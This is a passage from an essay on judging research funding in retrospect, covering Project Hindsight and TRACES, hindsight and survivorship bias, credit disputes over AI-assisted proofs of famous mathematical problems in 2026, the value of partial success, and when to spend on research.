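The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's undirected science, responded by commissioning a study called TRACES from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. TRACES covered five civilian technologies: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, a method of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can study them, and the magnetic ferrites used in early computer memory. Its researchers followed some of the work back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than fifty years before anyone sold a ferrite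 memory.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DOD | NSF |
| Cases | 20 weapons systems, mostly improved versions of older ones | 5 new civilian technologies |
| How far back | 20 years | As far as the 1850s |
| Events counted | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

The dates in TRACES allow an estimate of how much the 20-year window matters. About 70 percent of the undirected events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the events in research aimed at an application. Out of every 100 events, 70 were undirected, 20 were aimed at an application and 10 were development work. A 20-year window would keep 21 of the undirected events, about 12 of those aimed at an application and at most 10 of the development events, so the undirected share would fall from 70 percent to about half. The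 window therefore explains only part of the disagreement, because half is still far more than 0.3 percent.

The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies' findings. An improved missile reuses most of the science behind the old one, and Project Hindsight counted only what was new. TRACES examined technologies with no earlier version and stopped counting at the point of innovation, before engineers had made most of the improvements.

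The two groups also counted events differently. The DOD's teams included an event only if a new idea had led to an engineering application, which could leave out research that only helped people understand a problem. TRACES let the team for each technology decide which research was undirected, so two teams could classify the development of similar materials differently. A philosopher who had worked at the NSF complained that Project Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement.

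In TRACES, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, mostly outside the DOD study's 20-year window. Defenders of the window take the declining number of events the DOD's teams found towards its far end as a sign that they missed little by stopping there. But more than nine tenths of those events were technology, so the decline mainly shows when the engineering took place.

Each agency got an answer that favoured the kind of research it paid for. This doesn't make either answer false, but the DOD also changed its conclusion under pressure. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, an early draft said that recent undirected science had contributed very little. After the NSF and a White House science office expressed concern, the DOD rewrote this to say that recent science had contributed most when directed at a need.

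The two studies are compatible if improvements to existing technology depend mostly on recent engineering, while new technologies depend more on old undirected research. Neither percentage shows how a funder should divide a budget.

### Heart and lung medicine

In 1976 the medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried to settle a similar argument in their field. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous thirty years, such as open-heart surgery. With the help of advisers, they picked 529 articles essential to those advances. For 41 percent of the articles, the scientists had no clinical aim when they did the work. Comroe and Dripps classified 62 percent as basic research.

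Critics objected that Comroe and Dripps chose the articles knowing which advances had followed, and didn't explain their method well enough for anyone to repeat it. Comroe and Dripps also defined basic research broadly, including any study of the mechanism behind an effect, even if the subjects were patients.

In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues instead traced citations backwards from advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. They found that only 2 to 21 percent of the underlying research was basic, and judged the older method unreliable. But they studied a different field, and citations miss old discoveries that doctors now take for granted. It is much safer to conclude from Comroe and Dripps that work without a clinical aim has sometimes been essential to medicine than to rely on their percentages.

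### A verdict depends on its date

Ke and colleagues, who searched 22 million papers for work that went unnoticed for years, didn't have to ask experts which papers mattered. If cₜ is the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and m is its best year so far, its score is the sum, from year 0 to year m, of

(c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Suppose nobody cites a paper until the tenth year after publication, when it gets ten citations. The straight line from its first year to its best year rises by one citation a year, so the score is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A year earlier, the paper's score was 0, the same as that of a paper nobody will ever cite, so the measure can identify a neglected paper only after people start citing it.

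Ke and colleagues give the example of a 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. They imagined two particles that interact and then separate, so that measuring one lets a physicist predict the result of a measurement on the other with certainty. By Ke and colleagues' method, the paper's citations began to rise sharply in 1994, 59 years after publication. By then physicists were trying to use such linked particles for computing and secret codes.

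A reviewer in 1960 might have described the paper as a little-cited complaint about a successful theory, while a reviewer in 2000 would have called it a founding work. Neither would have been careless. The paper also became important for reasons its authors didn't intend, since later experiments went against the kind of theory Einstein hoped would replace quantum mechanics. (It was never obscure, as Niels Bohr replied to it within months, so the citations understate how much attention it got.)

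Verdicts on research can also become less favourable with time. In 1947 the mathematician Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure", roughly a consistent way of labelling their points with complex numbers. By 1951 mathematicians had the answer for every sphere except the six-dimensional one. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, describes an influential 1996 paper asserting that the six-dimensional sphere couldn't have one. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found one with the help of its model Claude. A reviewer in 2010 could have praised the 1996 paper for saving mathematicians from a hopeless search. Kakaes suggests that the paper was arguably one reason they had trouble finding the structure.

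Because verdicts change, a funder could review all its grants at several fixed times, such as 5, 15 and 30 years after they end. The less the ranking of grants in a field changes between the first two reviews and the last, the more the funder can rely on early verdicts in that field when deciding what to fund next.

### Knowing the result

Even when the review date is fixed, reviewers know how a project ended, and this affects their judgement of whether it was worth doing. In three experiments in the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the result of a scientific study tended to believe they would have expected it all along.

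This hindsight bias makes informative research look wasteful. Suppose a trial raises the probability that a treatment works from 40 to 90 percent. A reviewer who wrongly remembers having thought it 80 percent likely will credit the trial with a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 50, and may conclude that nobody needed to run it. The bias also makes reviewers judge reasonable projects too harshly when they fail. If a panel gives a project a one in four chance of success and it fails, people may say the failure was obvious from the start.

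Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias, but didn't eliminate it, by making people consider how the research could have turned out differently. A funder can do the same by asking reviewers of a finished project to explain, before they judge it, why the opposite result had been plausible. The experiments mainly concerned judgements by lay observers, so the effect may be larger or smaller among expert reviewers. A forecast from before the project began is safer, since reviewers then don't have to reconstruct what people expected.

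### Successes and forgone alternatives

Project Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all started from successes and worked backwards. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that succeeded.

Suppose 1,000 undirected projects lead to ten inventions, while 100 directed projects of the same size lead to five. Someone who traces the 15 inventions to their sources will credit two thirds of them to undirected research, even though a directed project was five times as likely to produce an invention. One has to count the projects that produced no invention to learn which kind of research is the better investment.

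The DOD partly allowed for this by comparing spending. Industry and other government agencies had spent about $6 billion on science and technology, while the DOD had spent $10 billion. If every dollar had been equally likely to help build weapons, roughly 40 percent of the contributions should have come from outside the DOD. But most outside research wasn't meant to help build weapons, so the comparison made the DOD's spending look better than it was.

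A success also doesn't show that the funder made the right choice, since nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. If the funder in the opening example had chosen the worm study and it had turned out to be worth 50, the drug trial would still have been the better choice given the evidence beforehand.

One success is therefore only weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose half of all funders are skilled and 20 percent of the projects they choose succeed, compared with 10 percent for the unskilled half. One successful grant raises the probability that a funder is skilled from 50 to 67 percent. Three successes in ten grants raise it to 78 percent. But if 100 unskilled funders each make ten grants, about seven of them will have three or more successes. Someone who copies the methods of the most successful funders may be copying people who were lucky.

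### Reaching a goal and disputing the credit

Mathematics should be among the easiest subjects to judge in retrospect, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. In 2026, AI systems reached two famous mathematical goals, and people still disagreed about who deserved credit.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, after a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a flow that develops a singularity when a smooth external force acts on it. The agents took 88 hours, and it took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

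Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the human work behind the solution. After 2013, most researchers attacked such problems with computer simulations and strict limits on the errors. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't need a computer. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a fluid without friction, but the external force in their solution was not smooth. Removing that defect was the main step left for the AI systems. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't name either of them.

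Their approach was unpopular. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who also built on the approach, says "almost nobody else" he knew of was working on it. A reviewer in 2022 who judged approaches by popularity would have ranked it low. Its success illustrates why a field should keep unusual approaches alive, but it doesn't show that the popular approach would have failed.

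Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI models to prove a related result for frictionless fluids, and had a computer-checked proof by 22 August. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair proved their result first, but Buckmaster suggested that the company might have benefited from work they had done using its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. A statement quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*, however, called any influence from Buckmaster's prompts impossible. Anyone can run the Lean proof, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes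 proof* points out, but doing so doesn't show where the ideas came from.

Even with a complete record, it might be unclear how to divide the credit. Suppose a result worth 100 needed both the human strategy and the AI agents. Each has a counterfactual value of 100, because there would have been no result without it, and the two add up to twice what the result is worth. Counterfactual value can help a funder who expects one contribution to go ahead decide whether to support the other, but it isn't a way to divide credit. If Buckmaster and Alpöge would soon have solved the prize problem themselves, the counterfactual value of OpenAI's agents was mainly that the solution came sooner.

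Mathematicians may also disagree about whether the goal was right. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but many experts had imagined a version without an external force. It isn't clear that the method extends to that version.

The other goal involved quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Nobody had proved that the full theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), few people had tried, because the problem seemed too hard, not very urgent and a poor basis for a career. OpenAI found a proof with AI and sent it to a committee of five experts. The proof covers only the first part of another Clay prize problem.

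In their committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. If the credit isn't corrected, someone who later traces the proof to its sources may undervalue that earlier research.

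### What to record in advance

Historians have a similar problem when they guess what closed archives contain. One historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had stopped mattering in 1940, but later archival discoveries showed that they kept causing diplomatic tension for decades. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) want historians to write down what they expect new evidence to show, how confident they are, and why. Others can check the guesses when the evidence appears, and the historians can't misremember what they expected.

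A funder can do the same when it awards a grant. The table shows what it might write down for the microscope, including some invented details that are not in the opening example.

| What to record | Example for the microscope |
|---|---|
| Forecast and reasons | A 10 percent chance of being worth 62, because 2 of 20 similar instruments came into wide use |
| What counts as success | At least 50 laboratories use it for work that older microscopes can't do |
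| Dates of review | 5, 15 and 30 years after the grant ends |
| Alternatives turned down | The drug trial, valued at 10, and the worm study, valued at 5 |
| Comparison group | Every instrument proposed that year, including those that failed or got no money |
| Earlier work it relies on | A list of designs, methods and software, which the team updates as it works |
| Judges | People who neither worked on the project nor chose it |

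Gill and colleagues also suggest that scholars with competing views agree beforehand on which evidence would count for each side. The DOD and the NSF could have agreed on one set of technologies, one time window and one definition of undirected research before counting. They would then probably have agreed on whether its share was 0.3 or 70 percent, even if they still disagreed about what that meant for their budgets.

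For finished projects, a funder can borrow another of their ideas, a tournament in which historians predict the contents of documents that only the organisers have read. The funder would give reviewers old proposals, including failures, with the results hidden, and ask which they would have funded. Reviewers might recognise the famous successes, so the test would work best with projects that few people remember.

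Reviewers should also count unforeseen benefits, such as the 1935 paper's later relevance to secret codes, but separately from the forecast ones. They should search for unforeseen benefits as hard in the comparison group as in the projects the funder chose.

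## What partial success is worth

According to its record, the microscope project is a success if 50 laboratories use the instrument. If only 30 do, the funder still gets a large part of what it hoped for. But a mathematician who completes 30 of the 50 steps in a proof hasn't proved the theorem. The microscope has a graded goal, where each step yields some value, while the proof has a threshold goal, which yields most of its value only when fully reached.

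People use "partial success" for at least four different things.

| What people call partial success | Example | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A share of a graded goal | 30 laboratories use the microscope instead of 50 | How much each extra laboratory gains |
| One needed part of a threshold goal | A team completes one of five steps in a proof | The chance that someone completes the other four |
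| A result on a similar but easier problem | A drug cures a disease in mice | Whether the method carries over to people |
| Knowledge that a route is closed | A trial shows that a protein has no role in a disease | How many people would otherwise have worked on it |

Closing a route can be worth a great deal. If five teams were each about to spend two years on the protein, the trial saves ten years of work, but it saves nothing if nobody was going to study it. An ordinary failed attempt rules out much less, since other versions of the idea may still work.

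### Parts that must all work

Suppose an approach works only if all five of its parts work, and each part independently has a 0.8 chance of working. The whole approach then works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Raising one part's chance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04, to that probability. If the other four parts had only a 0.2 chance each, the same improvement would add 0.1 × 0.2⁴, or 0.00016, which is 1/256 as much.

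In general, improving one part's chance of success raises the chance of reaching the goal by the size of that improvement multiplied by the chances of all the other parts. A funder therefore can't value a step towards a threshold goal without judging the rest of the plan. The table shows how the chance of reaching the goal changes as researchers finish the parts one by one.

| Parts finished | Chance of success if each remaining part has a 0.8 chance | Chance of success if each remaining part has a 0.2 chance |
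|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 1 | 41 percent | 0.16 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 3 | 64 percent | 4 percent |
| 4 | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

When a goal needs all of its parts, each finished part adds more than the one before. The opposite was true of teams working on rival approaches, because one team's success made another's unnecessary. This limits how far a funder should spread its money. Suppose it can finish four hard parts, and two goals each need five. Finishing four parts of one goal gives a 20 percent chance of reaching it, while finishing two parts of each gives only about a 1.6 percent chance of reaching either.

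The calculation treats the parts as independent. If all five depend on the same assumption, success with one is evidence that the others will work too, so it is worth more than its calculated value.

### Distance from an unknown goal

Closeness to a goal is hard to define, so asking how much closer a result brings the goal doesn't easily replace these calculations. Philosophers have struggled to define a theory's closeness to the truth, which they call truthlikeness, even when the truth is known. Karl Popper thought that science could progress from one false theory to another that was closer to the truth. In 1963 he proposed that theory B is closer than theory A if B implies every true statement that A implies, A implies every false statement that B implies, and the two don't imply exactly the same things.

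In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that, by this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. If B is false, it implies some false statement f. There are two ways it could improve on A:

- B might imply a truth t that A doesn't. Then B also implies "f and t", which is false because f is. A has to imply every falsehood that B does, so A implies "f and t", and therefore t after all.
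- B might avoid a falsehood g that A implies. Since A implies g, it also implies "either f is false or g is true", which is a true statement because f is false. B has to imply every truth that A does, so B implies this one. But B also implies f, so it implies g after all.

Miller showed that counting errors, an obvious alternative, gives different results depending on how one describes the facts. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast says cold, rainy and windy, and another says cold, dry and still. The first seems better because it makes one error instead of three. But one could also describe the weather by whether it is hot, whether "hot" and "rainy" are both true or both false, and whether "hot" and "windy" are both true or both false. Under that description, the first forecast makes three errors and the second makes one.

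| | Hot? | Same answer for hot and rainy? | Same answer for hot and windy? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Cold, rainy and windy | No | No | No | 3 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The new description contains the same information but reverses the order. A sensible reply is that the first count is right because people care about rain itself, not about whether two answers match. That reply works for weather because people know which features matter to them. Researchers pursuing a distant goal often don't know which features of a result matter, so they can't be sure that the features they are counting measure progress.

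People choosing a project also don't know where the goal is. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto suggested averaging the distance to each possible truth, weighted by its probability. Suppose route A has a 30 percent chance of leading to the goal and route B has a 70 percent chance. Four steps along route A are worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 steps on average, while two steps along route B are worth 1.4. The shorter advance is better, but calculating this requires a forecast of which route is right.

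### The Riemann hypothesis

Events in 2026 provide an unusually clear test of how well partial results indicate progress. The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it gives zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The numbers with that real part form the critical line.

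By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do, and failed, but raised the proven share to 67.2 percent. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, though this doesn't mean it ruled out 650 approaches.

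The new figure didn't mean that the original problem was two thirds solved. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect one either. Even a proven share of 100 percent would have left the question open, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, but their share of the whole numbers shrinks towards zero, from 10 percent of the first 100 to 0.1 percent of the first million.

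冷眸 (2026), in *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界*, puts the method's theoretical ceiling at about 68.2 percent, so it couldn't have reached 100 percent, and further work could have gained at most one more percentage point. The result still helped with a related question. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, the France-based mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed it by a more intuitive method, then went on to learn something new about how primes are distributed.

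In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis which says that the zeros' real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. The proof's best version sets that number at 7/8. If no zero has a real part above Θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most roughly x^Θ. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and the table shows the error bound each result implies for that count.

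| Result | Highest possible real part of a zero | Rough limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| August: 67.2 percent of zeros on the line | No new limit | No improvement |
| October: quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 7/8 | 10²¹ |
| November: Riemann hypothesis | 1/2 | 10¹² |

The August result doesn't improve the estimate, because it doesn't restrict where the remaining zeros can be. The October result does improve it, and gave people who wanted to use the hypothesis much of what they needed. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł, who helped to develop some of the techniques in the proof, says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. The Clay Institute's $1 million prize doesn't reward partial progress, however, so a limit of 7/8 didn't qualify.

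On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's checks and a separately written checker also accepted the proof.

### Which earlier results led to the proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. André Weil first proved a similar but easier statement, about curves over finite number systems, around 1940, and Stepanov found an elementary proof of it in 1969.

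Stepanov's argument limits how many points a curve can have by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at no more than 1,000 points, but if it is zero ten times over at each point, in the way that x² is zero twice over at x = 0, there can be no more than 100. Zeros that repeat more often therefore give a tighter limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude imitated one with a long chain of theta lifts, which build one highly symmetric function from another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length.

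The announcement's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, starts with an argument from OpenAI's October release that Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's without the repeated zeros. Alpöge praises OpenAI for including this argument even though another method gave a strictly stronger result. A funder who compared the two by their results would have picked the other method.

Alpöge also writes that it wasn't clear the hypothesis would be proved until the discovery of a new proof of results by Weil and Pierre Deligne, who had proved versions of the hypothesis for finite number systems. Mathematicians had known for decades that these theorems were true, so the new proof was valuable only for its method. This supports the earlier argument that the steps to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. The method of Stepanov's theorem led to the proof even though the theorem was about different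 objects, while work on the share of zeros on the critical line, which concerned the right function, seems not to have helped.

The August result came almost two months before the timeline begins, so the experts who saw no path from it were probably right. (Alpöge also helped write up that result, and the experience may have been useful in ways a timeline wouldn't record.) But Scientific American went further. In August, three months before Alpöge had a proof, it reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

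A result that doesn't help reach a goal can still be evidence that someone will reach it soon, because it shows what the people or machines working toward that goal can do. Forecasters seem to have underrated this evidence. Mowshowitz reports that in July forecasters on one site expected a solution in the 2040s, and that just before the proof they expected one around 2035. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, but few people can have expected a proof in 2026.

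### What nobody understands yet

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that two days after the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. The computer has checked the whole proof, so the gaps are in people's understanding.

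Until mathematicians reach a threshold goal, nobody can say which earlier results were necessary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If it needs all of that, a great many theorems were steps toward this goal, though the people who proved them didn't know it. If someone finds a short proof, most of those theorems weren't needed. Alpöge expects large simplifications. On 25 November a team at Anthropic cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, but the shorter code may still contain all the same ideas.

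Some mathematicians regard the proof itself as a partial success. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) tells students that the goal is understanding, and greets the proof with "Now the work on RH can begin". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas, but people can build on the method sooner. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to whole families of related functions, though that result still depends on three published theorems outside the computer-checked proof.

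### When partial success does harm

Partial success can make things worse if people treat it as full success. Suppose a river floods a town in one year out of ten and causes 10 units of damage each time, an average of 1 a year. Engineers improve the flood wall so that it fails only one year in fifty. Reassured, people build on the low ground, and each flood now causes 80 units of damage. The average loss rises to 1.6 a year, even though floods are five times rarer.

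Evidence can also give false assurance. Pál Turán studied a running total that starts at 1 and, for each later whole number n, adds 1/n if n has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and subtracts 1/n if it has an odd number. The total begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + 1/6. He showed that if it never became negative, the Riemann hypothesis would be true. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that it becomes negative infinitely often, so this approach could not work. Mathematicians later found that the total first becomes negative at n = 72,185,376,951,205. Someone who had checked every total up to 72 trillion would have found no exception, and the approach would have looked promising.

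Many finished parts can be just as misleading if the missing part is as hard as the whole problem. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof also became public, though Masullo himself said it was far from ready. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents went through the draft and found that the whole argument depends on one unproved step, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

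Visible progress also attracts people. Suppose five teams are working on a route that leads to the goal, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reaching it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. If a striking result on a route that can't reach the goal draws three teams away, that chance falls to 19 percent, even if the result is correct.

Defenders of partial progress can reply that most research is cumulative, so results that miss one goal become material for another. Stepanov's argument, still useful after 57 years, is a good example. The reply is especially strong in mathematics, where a theorem stays true whatever happens to the project that produced it, whereas a repair to one part of a machine can stop working when engineers change another part. But picking examples like Stepanov's introduces survivorship bias, and the reply also ignores opportunity cost. The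 three teams may produce some useful theorems, but they could have spent those years on the other route.

A funder can reduce these risks by asking how often dead ends reach the same milestone. Suppose 20 percent of approaches lead to the goal, and 90 percent of those reach a certain milestone. If 60 percent of dead ends also reach it, passing the milestone raises an approach's chance of being right only to 27 percent. If only 10 percent of dead ends reach it, the chance rises to 69 percent. The share of zeros on the critical line was a poor milestone by this standard, because a method that could never get past about 68 percent could still reach 67 percent.

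## What time costs: deadlines, waiting and cheap AI labour

A researcher who spends another month improving a finished result can't spend that month starting something new. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate this opportunity cost with a model borrowed from ecology. A bird should leave a bush once it finds berries there more slowly than the average rate it could get by moving between bushes, including flying time. Researchers in the model decide when to leave a project in the same way.

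### The price of a week

Each project starts with a discovery phase of fixed length s. The researcher then learns the project's value v and either abandons the project or develops it for a time t. The first part of that time, a, goes on work that any publication requires, such as making figures and formatting. The rest is for optional work, such as follow-up experiments or further checks. The project yields v × u(t), where u(t) is the share of its full value obtained by time t. This share stays at zero during the required work, then rises towards 1 with diminishing returns.

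The best development time is the one that maximises

v × u(t) − λt,

where λ is the most the researcher can earn per unit of time over a long series of projects. The researcher should keep going until another week would add less than λ, and should drop the project if even the best t leaves a negative result.

The right choices depend on λ, and λ depends on the choices, but only one value of λ is consistent with both. At that value, the average project produces λs more than its development time is worth (counting zero for abandoned projects), which equals the worth of the time spent on its discovery phase. If λ were any lower, projects would produce more than their time was assumed to be worth, so the researcher could do better than λ.

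For example, suppose discovery takes five weeks per project, the required work takes one week, and b further weeks obtain b/(b + 1) of the project's value. Of every six projects, one is worth 36 units, two are worth 9 and three are worth 3. A week of the researcher's time is then worth 1 unit. The researcher spends five further weeks on the best project and gets 30 units, spends two further weeks on each project worth 9 and gets 6 from each, and drops the other three. Discovery takes 30 weeks and development, including the required work, takes 12, so the six projects yield 42 units in 42 weeks.

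### Why faster work can be less thorough

Duede and colleagues ask what happens if language models speed up one phase at a time, assuming the models cost nothing and make no mistakes. The table applies their analysis to the example.

| What AI speeds up | Price of a week | Lowest value worth developing | Further weeks on the best project | Share of its value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 83.3 percent |
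| Discovery takes one week instead of five | 2.71 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 72.6 percent |
| Required work takes a quarter of a week instead of one | 1.07 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 82.7 percent |
| Discretionary work goes twice as fast | 1.14 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 87.4 percent |

Faster discovery makes another project quicker to find, so the researcher now drops the projects worth 9 and stops earlier on the best one. With less required work, even the projects worth 3 are worth publishing, but every project gets slightly less attention because the researcher's time has become more valuable. Of the three changes, only faster discretionary work makes the result more thorough. Duede and colleagues prove that these effects on thoroughness hold generally. Faster discretionary work could raise or lower the cut-off for publishing a project, depending on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

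They conclude that language models will push scientists to do "more, less well". This is too gloomy as a summary of their own model, since the researcher in the last row of the table produces 2.7 times as much value per week even with faster discovery. The loss of thoroughness does harm mainly if the skipped checks matter more to other people than to the researcher, as when someone else builds on an undetected error.

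A more serious problem is the assumption that the discovery phase reveals a project's value. If the researcher mistakes the project worth 36 for one worth 9, they will still develop it when a week costs 1 but abandon it when a week costs 2.71. Faster work can therefore make researchers more likely to abandon projects whose value shows late.

### Research now or later

Funders have to decide when to spend as well as what to spend on. Cotton-Barratt compares spending an extra dollar on a problem today with saving it and doing the research a year later. Either way, the funder has done the same amount of research by the end of next year. Spending now gives a chance of solving the problem a year sooner, while saving earns interest.

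If each doubling of total spending on a problem is equally likely to bring success, an extra dollar raises the chance of success by k/z, where z is total spending so far and k is higher for problems that look easier. If a solution is worth B a year, a dollar spent now returns an expected kB/z a year, while a dollar saved earns the interest rate i. The two are equal when z = kB/i, so the funder should keep spending until the total reaches that amount.

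Suppose there is an even chance of a solution before total spending reaches a thousand times its present level. Then k is 0.5/ln(1,000), or about 0.072. If past spending equals one year's benefit from a solution, an extra dollar spent now is worth 7.2 cents, compared with 3 cents of interest at 3 percent. The funder should go on spending until the total is about 2.4 times the yearly benefit. A two thirds chance of success within a hundredfold increase would justify a total of about 4.8 times the yearly benefit. (Cotton-Barratt gives the rougher figures of two and four.)

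The calculation assumes a single funder who can move research freely from one year to the next, but scientists are harder to set aside for a year than money. Cotton-Barratt also notes that i should include any change in the cost of research, which could now matter far more than interest. If AI makes the same research 20 percent cheaper next year, a funder who waits can do it for 80 cents out of $1.03 and keep 23 cents. That is more than the 7.2 cents from spending now, so the funder should wait.

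Comparing this year only with next year can also mislead. If the cost of research will stay flat next year and fall sharply the year after, the comparison may favour spending now even though waiting two years would be better. Cotton-Barratt rules this out by assuming that the value of spending, plotted against the date of spending, has only one peak.

### What to do early and what to leave

Some early work makes later work more productive, which a comparison between identical dollars of research leaves out. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked which work to do first when the danger may be decades away. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.)

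Ord's main reason to delay is what he calls nearsightedness. It is easier to see what will help with a problem when the problem is closer. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may discover that it addressed the wrong danger, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

Other kinds of work are worth more early on. Changing a field's direction does more good before many people have gone the wrong way. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Money can earn interest, and recruits can recruit others, so Ord thought an early hour of building a movement could yield a hundred hours of labour later. He warned, though, that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

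Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable as it would be later. He allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a danger is real or persuades other academics to take the subject seriously.

Cotton-Barratt later gave Ord another reason to start specific research early. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so each person's work will matter more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives in five years, after 100 person-years of work, and a 90 percent chance that it arrives in thirty years, after 10,000. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total, a year's work now is worth 100 times as much in the early case. The early case, though unlikely, then accounts for more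 than nine tenths of the expected value of working now.

### Work that extra people can't hurry

Some research work is serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Other work is parallel, so people can divide it between them. If a project has twelve months of each, one person needs 24 months to finish it, two need 18, and twelve need 13. Adding more people can't bring the total below twelve months, because the serial work still takes that long.

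A project with a long chain of steps should therefore start early, even if it will later have plenty of money and staff. Ord was less certain of this than of his other arguments. He didn't know how many years ahead such work needed to begin, and the business examples he had seen suggested a couple of years at most.

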